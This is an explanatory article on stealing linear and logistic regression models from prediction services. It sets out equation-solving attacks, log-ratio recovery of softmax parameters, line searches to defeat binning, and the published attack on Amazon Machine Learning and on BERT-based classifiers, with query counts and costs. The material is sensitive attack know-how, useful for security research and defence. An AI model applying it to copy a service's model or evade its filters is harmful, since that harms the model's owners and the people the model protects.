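# Stealing Linear and Logistic Regression Models: Recovering Parameters from Prediction Outputs

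## Linear and logistic models behind a prediction service

In model extraction, or model stealing, an attacker sends inputs to a machine-learning model, records the outputs, and uses them to work out the model's parameters or build a copy that behaves the same way. Linear and logistic regression are the simplest targets. Each computes a weighted sum using a short list of coefficients, and an attacker who can send enough inputs can often recover all the coefficients with school algebra. Banks still base much of their lending on such models. Below, the *target model* is the secret model, and a *query* is one input sent to it together with the output it returns.

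### The models and a worked example

Linear regression predicts a number from d input features x = (x1, ..., xd), for instance an insurance premium from a driver's age and yearly mileage. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the intercept b:

z = w·x + b = w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + wdxd + b

The result z is the score, which in linear regression is also the prediction. The d + 1 numbers (w, b) are the entire model, so anyone who has them can compute its predictions on a pocket calculator.

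Binary logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as a loan default. It computes the same score and passes it through the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1/(1 + e^(-z))

The logit function, z = ln(p/(1 - p)), inverts the sigmoid and gives the logarithm of the odds, which makes the weights easy to interpret. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) explains that a one-unit rise in feature i multiplies the odds by e^(wi) if the other features stay fixed, and that the intercept is the log-odds when every feature is zero. With more than two classes, the softmax function replaces the sigmoid. Each class k has its own weights and intercept, which give a score zk, and its probability is e^(zk) divided by the sum of e^(zj) over all classes j.

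A linear classifier returns only the sign of the score z, answering "yes" when z is at least 0 and "no" otherwise. The inputs with z = 0 form the decision boundary, which is a line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more. Logistic regression becomes a linear classifier when the service applies a threshold to p. A threshold of 0.5 gives the same boundary, because p = 0.5 exactly when z = 0. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that any other threshold on p also corresponds to a threshold on z, because the sigmoid is increasing and invertible.

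One small model serves as the example from here on:

p = sigmoid(0.5 + 2x1 - x2)

A logistic model with d = 2 features, weights w = (2, -1) and intercept b = 0.5 has three numbers for an attacker to find. At the input (0, 0), the score is 0.5 and the probability of "yes" is about 0.622. Raising x1 by one unit multiplies the odds by e^2, about 7.4, while raising x2 by one unit multiplies them by e^-1, about 0.37. The model predicts "yes" below the line x2 = 2x1 + 0.5, which is its decision boundary.

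### What the service returns and what the attacker knows

How hard the three numbers are to find depends mostly on the form of the answer. For the input (1, 0), the example model could sit behind any of these interfaces:

| Interface | Answer at (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| Score | 2.5 |
| Probability | 0.924142... |
| Rounded probability | 0.92 |
| Label | yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | "no" begins at (0, 0.5) |

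A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would have changed the decision. If we measure change by straight-line distance, the explanation here is the step from (1, 0) to the nearest point on the boundary.

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, rank interfaces in five levels: the label alone, the label with its probability, the probabilities of the top few classes, all the probabilities, and the raw scores. For a binary logistic model, the last four are nearly equivalent, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and the logit converts either one into the score. The remaining differences are whether the service returns a number or only a label, and how many digits the number has. The ranking does not include explanations, which Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That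 I Am Up to (No) Good*, treat as a separate kind of output that a service returns in addition to a label or a probability.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) surveyed five machine-learning platforms in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision probabilities along with the label, while PredictionIO returned only the label. Some platforms also answered queries that left features blank. Those defaults are ten years old, but the commercial arrangement has not changed much. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe cloud platforms that typically charge per query and expose only inputs and outputs.

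Most attacks on these models assume that the attacker knows the number of features, the type of model and the range of values each feature may take. Knowing the number of features is a mild assumption, since customers need the feature list to send a query. Knowing the model type is a less safe assumption. Tramèr and colleagues found that some platforms told users the model class, and BigML also published the range, mean and standard deviation of each feature, but Google did not say which training algorithm it used. Permitted ranges matter because they limit where the attacker can probe. Otto and colleagues let inputs take any real value, which works for proofs, but a form that asks for an applicant's age does not accept negative numbers. Services may also transform an input before scoring it, in which case the attacker does not see the x that enters the formula.

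### Why labels leave one number open

Multiplying every parameter of the example by 10 gives the score 5 + 20x1 - 10x2, which has the same sign as the original score at every input. The two models therefore return identical labels, and if the service returns only labels, no number of queries can tell them apart. Their probabilities still differ a great deal. At (0, 0), the original model gives 0.622 and the scaled model gives 0.993.

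Labels therefore determine (w, b) only up to a scaling factor, which must be positive because a negative one would keep the same boundary but swap "yes" and "no". In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) use this freedom to set one non-zero weight to 1 or -1 and measure the others relative to it. On that scale, the example becomes w = (1, -0.5) and b = 0.25.

A secret threshold creates a second, smaller ambiguity. If a lender says "yes" only when p is at least 0.8, the score must be at least ln 4, about 1.386. The visible boundary is then 2x1 - x2 = 0.886, and an attacker who sees only labels cannot tell how much of that constant comes from the intercept and how much from the threshold.

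How much this limits the attacker depends on what the copy is for. Scaling the scores by a positive factor and shifting the intercept does not change their order, so the copy ranks applicants exactly as the original does. However, it cannot reproduce the probabilities, which a lender needs if it sets interest rates by the probability of default.

### Three degrees of success

Exact recovery of the parameters is the most ambitious goal. The next is what Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent extraction, which produces a copy that returns the same answer on every possible input. These goals differ for neural networks, since one can reorder or rescale the internal units without changing any output. They coincide for a binary logistic model that returns exact probabilities, because two such models that agree on every input have the same linear scores, and therefore the same weights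 and intercept, as long as the features can vary independently of each other. If the service returns only labels, an equivalent copy is possible but the exact parameters are out of reach, because multiplying the weights and intercept by the same positive constant leaves every label unchanged.

The third goal is high agreement, often called fidelity, which means the copy and the target give the same label on most inputs that matter. Accuracy instead compares the copy's labels with the truth. A copy can predict real defaults more accurately than the target and still be a poor replica, because it fails to repeat the target's mistakes.

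Agreement also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues measure it on held-out test data that resemble the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole permitted range. For the uniform inputs, they found that 10,000 draws were enough for a stable estimate. The two measurements can differ. Suppose a copy of the example model ignores x2 and uses the score 0.5 + 2x1. If both features range uniformly from -1 to 1, the copy agrees with the target on 87.5% of inputs. If real customers all have an x2 between -0.1 and 0.1, agreement among them is 98.75%, even though the copy lacks one of the three parameters.

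Neither figure measures the error in the predicted probabilities. Multiplying every parameter in the example by 10 leaves all the labels unchanged but shifts the probability at (0, 0) by 37 percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues therefore separately report the distance between the predicted probabilities, which for two classes is the absolute difference between the two values of p.

### Motives and history

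Tramèr and colleagues list three reasons to steal a model. The first is to save money, since Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries at the time and a customer who copies the model early can stop paying. The second is evasion, since a spammer or fraudster who knows a filter's weights knows what to change to get past it. The third is to learn about the people in the training data, because several techniques for doing this work better when the attacker has the model's parameters. The motive determines what the attacker needs to recover, and evasion does not require a full copy.

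Research on the problem began with the study of how spammers evade filters. Early work assumed that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. In 2005, Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption and asked how many test messages a spammer needs to find one that gets through with few changes. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. One of these, a "maximum entropy" model, is logistic regression under another name. The attacker in their study saw only the filter's labels. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues studied commercial cloud services and pointed out that when a service returns probabilities, each answer gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown parameters. Research then shifted towards neural networks, and of the 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour that Oliynyk and colleagues gathered, 47 concern image classifiers. Interest in linear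 models returned with the demand for explanations, which is the setting of Otto and colleagues' work of February 2026.

### Who still uses linear scoring models

Logistic regression models are still worth stealing in 2026, at least in lending. Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026), in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, write that logistic regression remains the industry standard for estimating the probability that a borrower defaults, which lenders use to price loans, set aside provisions and calculate regulatory capital. One of the four researchers works at the Danish lender Nykredit, and the study uses the accounts of 307,127 of its borrowers. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) finds that logistic regression became dominant in the 1990s and that nothing has displaced it in regulated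 retail lending since.

Lenders keep using logistic regression even though it often predicts worse than more complex models. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.734 for logistic regression and 0.792 for a neural network on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter; guessing gives 0.5.) Banks accept the weaker predictions to have a model whose workings they can show to a supervisor. *findr* (2026) gives the usual reasons for this choice, which are that logistic regression outputs probabilities, auditors can check it, and staff can explain it. Legal duties to explain decisions also favor it. The gap in performance may be narrowing. Brunholm and colleagues fed daily account histories, instead of monthly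 summaries, into a form of logistic regression and matched XGBoost, a strong method that combines many decision trees.

On the other side, *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a European Central Bank (ECB) newsletter article, reports from workshops with 13 banks that models built from decision trees are the main AI tool for credit scoring. But the ECB picked those banks because they already used AI. Ten of them used it for credit scoring, about two-thirds of the large supervised banks that reported such systems in production. That implies a total of around fifteen, compared with 110 banks that filed data for 2024. Even in the sample, the new models mostly run alongside older tools, according to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025).

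Firmer counts are hard to find, partly because sources disagree on whether logistic regression is AI. The European Banking Authority's *Special topic* on AI lists regression analysis among the AI methods that most EU banks use. A May 2026 position paper in the Bundestag lobby register argues that such models are not AI because they are simple and anyone can read each feature's influence off the parameters. Being this easy to interpret also makes the parameters worth stealing.

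Outside lending, the evidence is thinner. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) mentions that firms often use regression in underwriting as well as in credit risk, and Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether an adversary could reverse-engineer car insurance rates. For medicine, Tramèr and colleagues say only that logistic regression is common in medical science, which does not show that hospitals pay for predictions from secret models.

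Not all of these widely used models are open to attack, because every method in the extraction literature requires an attacker who can choose inputs and see the outputs. The default models that Brunholm and colleagues describe use overdrafts, available funds and credit utilisation, which the bank computes from its own records, so a borrower cannot simply enter a different balance. An applicant has more control over the inputs to a scorecard for new applicants, which uses income statements and household budgets that the applicant supplies, but each attempt requires a loan application. A model is exposed when brokers, partner firms or paying customers can query it at will through a programming interface. Some of the ECB's 13 banks obtain their models from specialised vendors, in certain cases as "model-as-a-service".

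## Solving for the parameters from scores and probabilities

If a service returns exact scores or probabilities, an attacker can find the parameters of a linear or logistic model by solving simultaneous equations. Researchers call this an equation-solving attack. The attacker needs one query per unknown parameter for a linear or binary logistic model, and can need fewer than one per parameter for a model with several classes.

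### One equation per answer

Suppose an attacker sends an input x to a linear regression model and receives the score z. In the equation w·x + b = z, the attacker knows z and every feature value. Only the d weights and the intercept are unknown, and the equation is linear in them. Several queries give a system of such equations, which in matrix form is

Xθ = z

Each row of X is one input with a 1 added at the end, θ is the column of unknowns (w1, ..., wd, b), and z is now the column of returned scores. With d + 1 queries, X is square, and if it has an inverse, the solution to Xθ = z is θ = X^(-1)z.

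With fewer than d + 1 queries, the system has more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many models fit the same answers. Exactly d + 1 queries suffice if the rows (x, 1) are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. With two features, this means the three inputs cannot lie on one straight line. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) give the scores 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 in the example model, but the third score follows from the other two. The attacker learns only that b = 0.5 and w1 + w2 = 1, which fits the true weights (2, -1) but also (0, 1) and (5, -4).

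Tramèr and colleagues state the condition slightly wrongly. They require the inputs x themselves to be linearly independent, which is impossible for d + 1 vectors with d coordinates. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) correctly require linear independence of the inputs with the 1 included. They describe any extraction attack by the number of queries, the largest error allowed in the copy, and the probability of staying within that error. For linear regression, d + 1 queries give zero error with probability 1.

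The easiest inputs to use are the all-zero input, whose score is b, and the d inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, whose scores are b + w1, b + w2 and so on. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues use the same method in their conference slides for a model without an intercept, where each score is a weight. If the service rejects zeros, the attacker can start from any permitted input and change one feature at a time. The change in the score divided by the change in the feature is that feature's weight.

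Random inputs also work. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) proves that up to n vectors drawn uniformly from an n-dimensional cube are linearly independent with probability 1. The same reasoning applies when each input has a 1 appended, because d + 1 random points almost never lie on one hyperplane. The attacker therefore doesn't have to choose the inputs. The records of d + 1 real customers would work, as long as the attacker knows what they contain and they don't all lie on one hyperplane.

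Some features cannot vary independently. If a form has two boxes and the applicant must tick exactly one, then x1 + x2 = 1 for every permitted input, and no number of queries will separate the two weights from the intercept. This barely hinders the attacker, because any solution that fits enough permitted inputs also gives the right score on all the others.

### Undoing the sigmoid

A logistic regression service returns p instead of z. The attacker applies the logit to each answer and gets

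ln(p/(1 - p)) = w·x + b

which is the same linear equation as before, so d + 1 queries are again necessary and sufficient. Three queries are enough for the example model:

| Query | Probability returned | Logit | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w1 + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | -0.5 | w2 + b = -0.5 |

Subtracting b from the last two equations gives w = (2, -1). The table shows the probabilities to four decimals, but the logits are computed from the unrounded values. A later section covers what happens when the service rounds its answers.

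It makes sense to check the recovered model with one more query. The model predicts a probability of 0.8176 at (1, 1). If the service returns that number, the attacker has good evidence that the target is a logistic model in these two features. Any other number means an assumption was wrong, for instance because the service transforms its inputs or uses a different kind of model. Without the extra query, the attacker would not notice the error, since three equations in three unknowns have a solution whether or not the assumptions are true.

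None of these queries depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can write the whole list in advance and, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, submit it as a single batch request.

Surveys sometimes give higher query counts. Zhao and colleagues give a range of one to four queries per parameter for linear models. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), another survey of model stealing, gives the same range for equation-solving attacks in general and says that the number depends on the type of target. A binary logistic model with exact answers takes one query per parameter.

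### Tests on binary models

Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on six public two-class data sets, which stood in for proprietary ones. They scaled numeric features to the range from -1 to 1, gave each category its own column, trained a logistic regression on 70% of each set's records, and extracted it with d + 1 queries. Two of the data sets were synthetic, with two features each. The others were Diabetes (8 features), Breast Cancer (10), Adult, used to predict income (108), and Mushrooms (112). The attacks took between 3 and 113 queries, averaging 41.

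In all six cases, the copy gave the same label as the target on every input tried, from both the held-out test data and a uniformly random sample. The predicted probabilities differed by less than 10^-9, so the copies were practically exact. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that an attack of this kind would cost less than $0.10 on Google's platform. At Google's minimum price in 2016, even the 113 queries for Mushrooms cost less than six cents.

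The researchers ran these experiments locally on models they had trained themselves, with answers at full precision. The results confirm that the algebra works in ordinary computer arithmetic with up to 113 unknowns, but they don't show how a commercial service would respond. Tramèr and colleagues tested that separately on Amazon's platform, which also transformed the inputs.

The price of the attack depends on the number of features, d, not on how much data the owner collected. The owner trained on about 34,000 of the Adult data set's 48,842 records, and 109 predictions were enough to reproduce the resulting model. Extraction therefore saves money for any customer who expects to need more than d + 1 predictions. Tramèr and colleagues also describe how a customer could cheat a platform that charges little for training and recovers the cost through prediction fees. The customer can have the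 platform train on a huge data set, buy d + 1 predictions, and then use the extracted model instead of buying more.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, the denominator of each softmax probability is a sum that contains every unknown parameter, which makes the equation look much harder than the binary one. But the sum is the same for every class, so it cancels when the attacker divides one probability by another. Numbering the classes from 0 and taking logarithms gives

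ln(pi/p0) = zi - z0 = (wi - w0)·x + (bi - b0)

This equation is linear in the differences between the parameters of class i and those of class 0. An answer that lists the probabilities of all c classes gives c - 1 such equations, one for each class other than 0. Each of these classes has its own d + 1 unknown differences, but the matrix X is the same for all of them, so d + 1 exact answers are enough for any number of classes.

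The attacker recovers only differences because softmax probabilities contain nothing more. Suppose that "yes" has weights (5, 3) and intercept 2, and "no" has weights (3, 4) and intercept 1.5. The differences are (2, -1) and 0.5, so this model returns exactly the probabilities of the example model. Adding the same weights and the same intercept to every class raises all the scores by an equal amount, which cancels in the division. The attacker can simply set the parameters of class 0 to zero and will have a copy that returns the right probabilities everywhere. (In exact arithmetic the common shift stays hidden for good, although Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recover it from rounding effects in language-model services that let users adjust the scores.)

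An attacker who knows how the owner trained the model may be able to narrow down the shift. Training often includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Among all models with the same probabilities, that sum is smallest when each feature's weights average zero across the classes. The attacker can shift the recovered weights to meet this condition and obtain the owner's weights. The intercepts remain undetermined if the penalty excludes them, as it often does.

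Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues derive the log-ratio result and use it to attack text classifiers. Their targets combine BERT, a public language model that turns a text into a list of 512 or 768 numbers, with a private softmax layer that assigns the text to a class. The attacker can run BERT independently and so knows exactly what enters the private layer. On a task with two classes (positive and negative sentiment), 513 and 769 queries, the d + 1 that the algebra requires, gave copies that agreed with the target on all the validation data. The queries were ordinary sentences from the task's test set. On a task with three classes, the researchers used about twice as many queries as the layer had inputs and again reached full agreement. They prefer to collect some extra equations and find the best fit, because solving a system with only the minimum number of equations can magnify small numerical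 errors.

The method requires exact knowledge of x. When the owner retrained BERT along with the private layer, the attacker knew the layer's inputs only approximately. Agreement on the sentiment task then fell to 79% for the smaller model and 83% for the larger one, even with 1,821 queries.

Taking the ratio also requires the probabilities of at least two classes from the same response. For a binary model, one probability is enough because the two sum to 1. If a ten-class model returns only the probability of the most likely class, the attacker cannot form a ratio, so the sum in the denominator does not cancel.

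### The numerical approach to softmax

Tramèr and colleagues searched numerically for the parameters that best reproduced the returned probabilities, much as one would train a new model, rather than using log-ratios. With a penalty on large weights, this search has a single optimum, so it cannot get stuck at a poor solution. They wrote that the softmax system is non-linear and "has no analytic solution". The equations are non-linear as they wrote them, but for exact softmax probabilities, log-ratios give an analytic solution.

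Their main test targeted a model that predicts race from the Adult data. It has 105 features and five classes, so it has 5 × 106 = 530 parameters. With 265 queries, the softmax copy agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs and 99.75% of uniformly random inputs. With 530 queries, it agreed on all of them. The search took about three seconds on a laptop.

The log-ratio argument shows that 106 exact answers would have been enough. The 265 answers supply 1,060 linear equations for 424 unknown differences, so a lack of information cannot explain the small errors at that number of queries. The search probably causes them, since the penalty shifts the solution slightly away from the target and the solver stops once it is close enough.

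Tramèr and colleagues then repeated the attack on all seven of their data sets with more than two classes, using one query per model parameter. The copies matched every label, and the distance between the predicted probabilities stayed below 10^-7. The last column below shows how many exact answers the log-ratio method would need for a softmax model of the same size.

| Data set | Classes | Features | Queries used | Log-ratio minimum |
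|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Iris | 3 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| 5-Class | 5 | 20 | 105 | 21 |
| Steak Survey | 5 | 40 | 205 | 41 |
| GSS Survey | 3 | 101 | 306 | 102 |
| Adult (Race) | 5 | 105 | 530 | 106 |
| Digits | 10 | 64 | 650 | 65 |

The experiments used an average of 260 queries, while the log-ratio count gives an average of 49. An owner who estimates the risk from the published experiments will therefore overestimate the number of queries an attack needs by a factor equal to the number of classes, which is ten for Digits.

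The difference matters more for large models. Tramèr and colleagues also copied a softmax model with 412,160 unknowns that recognises the faces of 40 people from images of 10,304 pixels. They used 41,216 queries and ten hours of computation, and the copy's probabilities were off by about 0.001. They made four times as many queries as there are pixels, so if every answer had listed all 40 probabilities exactly, about a quarter of the queries would have determined the model completely.

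The numerical search is still useful because it tolerates small errors in the model's outputs, and the same code works for neural networks and for the one type of multiclass regression that cannot be solved with log-ratios.

### One-vs-rest models

That type is the one-vs-rest model. Here the owner trains a separate binary logistic regression for each class, which estimates the probability of that class against all the others. The separate probabilities don't add up to 1, so the service divides each by their total:

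pi = sigmoid(zi)/(sigmoid(z0) + sigmoid(z1) + ... )

If the service returned the separate probabilities, the attacker could apply the logit to each one and would need only d + 1 queries. Instead, the service divides them by their total, which the attacker doesn't know and which changes from input to input. Taking ratios still cancels the total, but it leaves a ratio of two sigmoids, whose logarithm is not linear in the scores. Suppose class 0 has a score of 0 and the score of class 1 rises from 1 to 2 to 3. The log-ratio also goes from 1 to 2 to 3 in a softmax model, but in a one-vs-rest model it goes from 0.38 to 0.57 to 0.64, because the sigmoid flattens out near 1.

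The attacker also needs more queries. Each answer still contains c - 1 independent numbers, but raising all the scores equally now changes the probabilities, so the attacker must solve for all c(d + 1) parameters. The race model has 530 parameters and each answer gives four equations, so the attacker needs at least 133 queries, compared with 106 for softmax. The attacker may need more, since a non-linear system can have several solutions even when it has as many equations as unknowns.

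The numerical search worked well in practice. The one-vs-rest copy of the race model matched the target on 99.98% of inputs after 265 queries and on all of them after 530, and the search took less than four seconds. Switching from softmax to one-vs-rest would therefore give a model's owner very little protection against extraction.

### Other link functions

The logit step works because the attacker knows the function that turns scores into answers and can invert it. Statisticians call the inverse the link function, and many models outside machine learning services differ from logistic regression only in their link. A probit model uses the cumulative normal distribution in place of the sigmoid. Poisson regression, a standard model for counts such as the number of insurance claims in a year, predicts an expected count of e^z. The example's parameters would give these answers under each model:

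| Query | Score | Logistic | Probit | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6225 | 0.6915 | 1.649 |
| (1, 0) | 2.5 | 0.9241 | 0.9938 | 12.18 |
| (0, 1) | -0.5 | 0.3775 | 0.3085 | 0.607 |

To recover the scores, the attacker applies the inverse normal CDF to the probit answers and the natural logarithm to the Poisson answers. The equations are then the same, and d + 1 queries are enough for any link that is known and one-to-one. A scorecard that reports points is no harder to attack if the points are a linear rescaling of the log-odds, but the attacker gets the weights in points and would need the scale to compute probabilities. If a service caps its answers, say at 0.99, the link is no longer one-to-one for high scores, so the attacker has to choose inputs whose answers fall below the cap.

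An attacker who doesn't know the link can test candidate links on evenly spaced inputs, since equal steps in a feature must produce equal steps in the score. In the logistic example, the inputs (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, 0) return 0.6225, 0.8176 and 0.9241. The logit turns these into evenly spaced scores of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The inverse normal CDF gives unequal steps of 0.59 and 0.53, which rules out a probit model.

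An attacker who identifies the target's model type can make a more accurate copy and learn more from it. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked the softmax version of the race model as if they did not know its type, by fitting a neural network with 1,000 hidden units. They used 5,300 queries, ten times as many as before. The network matched 99.5% of the labels, and its probabilities were off by about 0.01, compared with less than 10^-7 for the copy of the correct type. It also had 111,005 parameters, compared with the target's 530, so the attacker would learn much less from it about how the target weighs each feature.

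### Support vector regression

Support vector regression predicts a number, like linear regression, but ignores small errors during training. This affects the learned weights but not the attack, because the linear version still predicts w·x + b, and d + 1 queries recover w and b.

The attack also works on models with a quadratic kernel, whose predictions depend on squares and products of features. With two features, such a model is a weighted sum of x1, x2, x1^2, x2^2 and x1x2 plus a constant, so it has six unknowns. With d features, it has d^2/2 + 3d/2 + 1. The attacker can compute the squares and products for each input and treat them as additional features of an ordinary linear model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* lists this number of queries for the attack by Reith and colleagues on quadratic models, with 100% agreement. The number grows from 6 queries for two features to 5,151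 for a hundred, which would cost less than $3 at $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

*Efficiently Stealing your Machine Learning Models* (Reith, Schneider and Tkachenko, 2019) focuses mainly on services that protect the model with cryptography. In secure multi-party computation, the customer and the provider compute a prediction together without the customer seeing the model or the provider seeing the input. The researchers attacked a published system of this general kind, which uses encrypted computation and support vector regression to locate people inside a building. They extracted a highly accurate copy with 854 queries, and estimated that the attack would cost $0.09 on Amazon's platform and take seven minutes over the internet. The encryption kept the parameters secret during the calculation, but the attack uses only the predictions, which the customer has to receive.

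## Recovering a model whose inputs are transformed before scoring

To solve for the weights, the attacker needs the exact numbers that enter the weighted sum, and customers of a real service often don't have them. They send raw fields, such as income, age and job title, and the service converts these into features before it computes the score. Tramèr and colleagues call this indirect access. The usual conversions are scaling numbers, turning categories into 0/1 columns and cutting numeric ranges into bins. Scaling doesn't hinder the attack, categories leave some individual weights undetermined, and bins account for most of the extra queries.

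### Scaling

Many services standardize each numeric field by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Google Cloud's *Automatic feature preprocessing* describes this as the default for numeric columns in most models in BigQuery ML, which trains and runs models inside a database. *Linear Learner Algorithm*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the same default for linear models in SageMaker AI, the AWS machine-learning platform.

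Suppose the two features of the example model are x1 = (income - 40)/20 and x2 = (age - 45)/10, with income in thousands of dollars. Substituting them into the score gives

z = 0.5 + 2(income - 40)/20 - (age - 45)/10 = 1 + 0.1·income - 0.1·age

This is still a linear model, now with weights (0.1, -0.1) and intercept 1. An attacker who knows nothing about the scaling can recover these numbers by sending three raw records and solving the same three equations as before. The copy gives the same probability as the original model for every applicant. The attacker would also need the means and standard deviations to recover the owner's internal weights (2, -1), but those weights are mainly useful for comparing fields measured in different units.

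If the model takes the logarithm of income before scoring, the score is no longer linear in income. The attacker can detect this with the same evenly spaced queries that identify an unknown link function, and can then use the logarithm of income as the feature instead.

### Categories as columns

One-hot encoding gives each category its own column. In Google Cloud's example, a fruit field with the values apple, banana and cranberry becomes three columns, and every record has a 1 in exactly one of them. The three columns always add up to 1, like the pair of tick boxes described earlier, so the equations are dependent.

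Consider a loan form with two fields, income (low or high) and housing (owner or tenant). One-hot encoding turns them into four columns, so the model has five parameters. These two versions give identical scores for every completed form:

| Parameter | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.5 | 1 |
| Low income | 0 | -1 |
| High income | 2 | 1 |
| Owner | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tenant | -1 | -0.5 |

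Version A is the example model with x1 = 1 for high income and x2 = 1 for tenants. In both versions, a low-income owner scores 0.5, a high-income owner 2.5, a low-income tenant -0.5 and a high-income tenant 1.5. Adding any constant to all the weights of one field and subtracting it from the intercept changes none of these scores. The fourth score can be calculated from the other three, so three queries are enough to copy the model's behaviour. In general, each complete set of columns reduces the number of queries the attacker needs by one and leaves one number undetermined.

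The attacker can choose a single set of weights by setting one weight per field to zero, as in version A. BigQuery ML offers owners the same convention, called dummy encoding, which drops the most frequent category of each field. If the owner's training penalised the squared weights but not the intercept, and the service did not rescale the 0/1 columns, the owner's weights are those of version B, because they have the smallest sum of squares.

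The ambiguity disappears if customers encode the inputs themselves. SageMaker AI's linear learner takes a numeric vector, so an attacker with direct access to the model can send inputs that no real applicant could produce, including the all-zero and single-1 vectors that isolate each parameter.

### Bins and line searches

Binning lets a linear model fit a nonlinear relationship. According to AWS's *Data Transformations Reference*, Amazon Machine Learning, the service that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, can split a numeric field into 5 to 1,000 bins, each holding an equal share of the values. Each bin gets its own column and weight, so the score changes in steps as the field's value increases.

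Suppose the loan form asks for an income between $0 and $100,000, and the service counts anything from $30,000 up as high. An attacker who doesn't know about the bins might query the service for an owner at both ends of the range, get scores of 0.5 and 2.5, and conclude that every $10,000 adds 0.2. The attacker's copy then gives a score of 1.5 at $50,000, where the target gives 2.5.

A line search finds the edge. The answer at $50,000 is the same as at $100,000, so the edge must be lower. The answer at $25,000 is the same as at $0, so the edge is between $25,000 and $50,000. Ten halvings of the original $0 to $100,000 range locate it to within $100, and 17 to within $1. With more bins, the attacker repeats the search on every interval whose ends give different answers. It also makes sense to test some points in the middle, because the search can miss bins that lie between two bins with equal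 weights.

The search relies on the bin edges staying the same between queries. They normally do, because otherwise the model would apply its weights to the wrong ranges. Microsoft's *Group Data into Bins*, the manual page for a binning tool in Azure Machine Learning, tells customers to use the same bin locations and widths for training and prediction.

### The 2016 attack on Amazon

Tramèr and colleagues put these steps together against Amazon Machine Learning, which used logistic regression for classification and did not let customers download their models. They attacked only models that they had trained themselves in their own accounts, and they informed the affected services in February 2016. They assumed that the attacker knows the raw fields but not the distribution of the training data. The attack had four steps:

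1. Vary each numeric field across its range and use line searches to find every value where the answer changes, to a precision of 0.001.
2. Use these edges to convert raw records into 0/1 columns locally.
3. Send records with only one field filled in. Amazon set all the columns of an omitted field to 0, so the logit of each answer is the intercept plus one weight.
4. Subtract the intercept to isolate the weight.

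An empty record would return the intercept. If the service rejects empty records, the attacker can calculate the intercept from three other scores. In version A of the loan model, high income alone scores 2.5, tenant alone scores -0.5, and the two together score 1.5. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third gives the intercept, 0.5. The same calculation gives 1 in version B, so if the service accepts incomplete records, the attacker can also tell which version it uses.

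AWS's *Requesting Real-time Predictions* tells customers they can omit variables from a record if they have no value for them, and warns only that the prediction may be less accurate.

| Model | Binning | Queries | Seconds | Price | Queries if the attacker sends features directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | Yes | 278 | 28 | $0.03 | 3 |
| Digits | No | 650 | 70 | $0.07 | 650 |
| Iris | Yes | 644 | 68 | $0.07 | 15 |
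| Adult | Yes | 1,485 | 149 | $0.15 | 109 |

All four copies matched their targets on every input tested. The prices are based on Amazon's charge of $0.0001 per prediction, rounded up to the next cent. The times are mostly due to the service's delay of about a tenth of a second per prediction. The last column gives the counts from the researchers' local experiments, in which they did the encoding themselves. For Digits they switched binning off, so the attack was the same as the local one.

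For the other three models, the encoding multiplied the number of queries by 14 to 93. Most of the increase comes from the line searches, since finding an edge takes about ten queries and each weight needs only one. The researchers reused the answers from the line searches when they solved for the weights. Even with the extra queries, the most expensive attack cost 15 cents.

Omitting fields seems less essential to the attack than Tramèr and colleagues suggest. They consider it an important help because full records can make it difficult to build a solvable system of equations. But an attacker can change one field at a time in a full record, as with a service that rejects zeros, and learn the differences between the weights within each field. A copy needs only these differences to score complete records, so a service that merely refused incomplete records would still be easy to copy.

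### Testing guesses about the model

For the Amazon attack, Tramèr and colleagues needed details about one-hot encoding and the handling of missing fields that they could not find in the documentation. They guessed these details, extracted a model based on the guess and checked whether it predicted further answers correctly, a method they call extract-and-test. The attacker collects one set of answers for extraction and holds back another for testing, then tries each candidate model on the same data. Only candidates that require a line search need additional queries.

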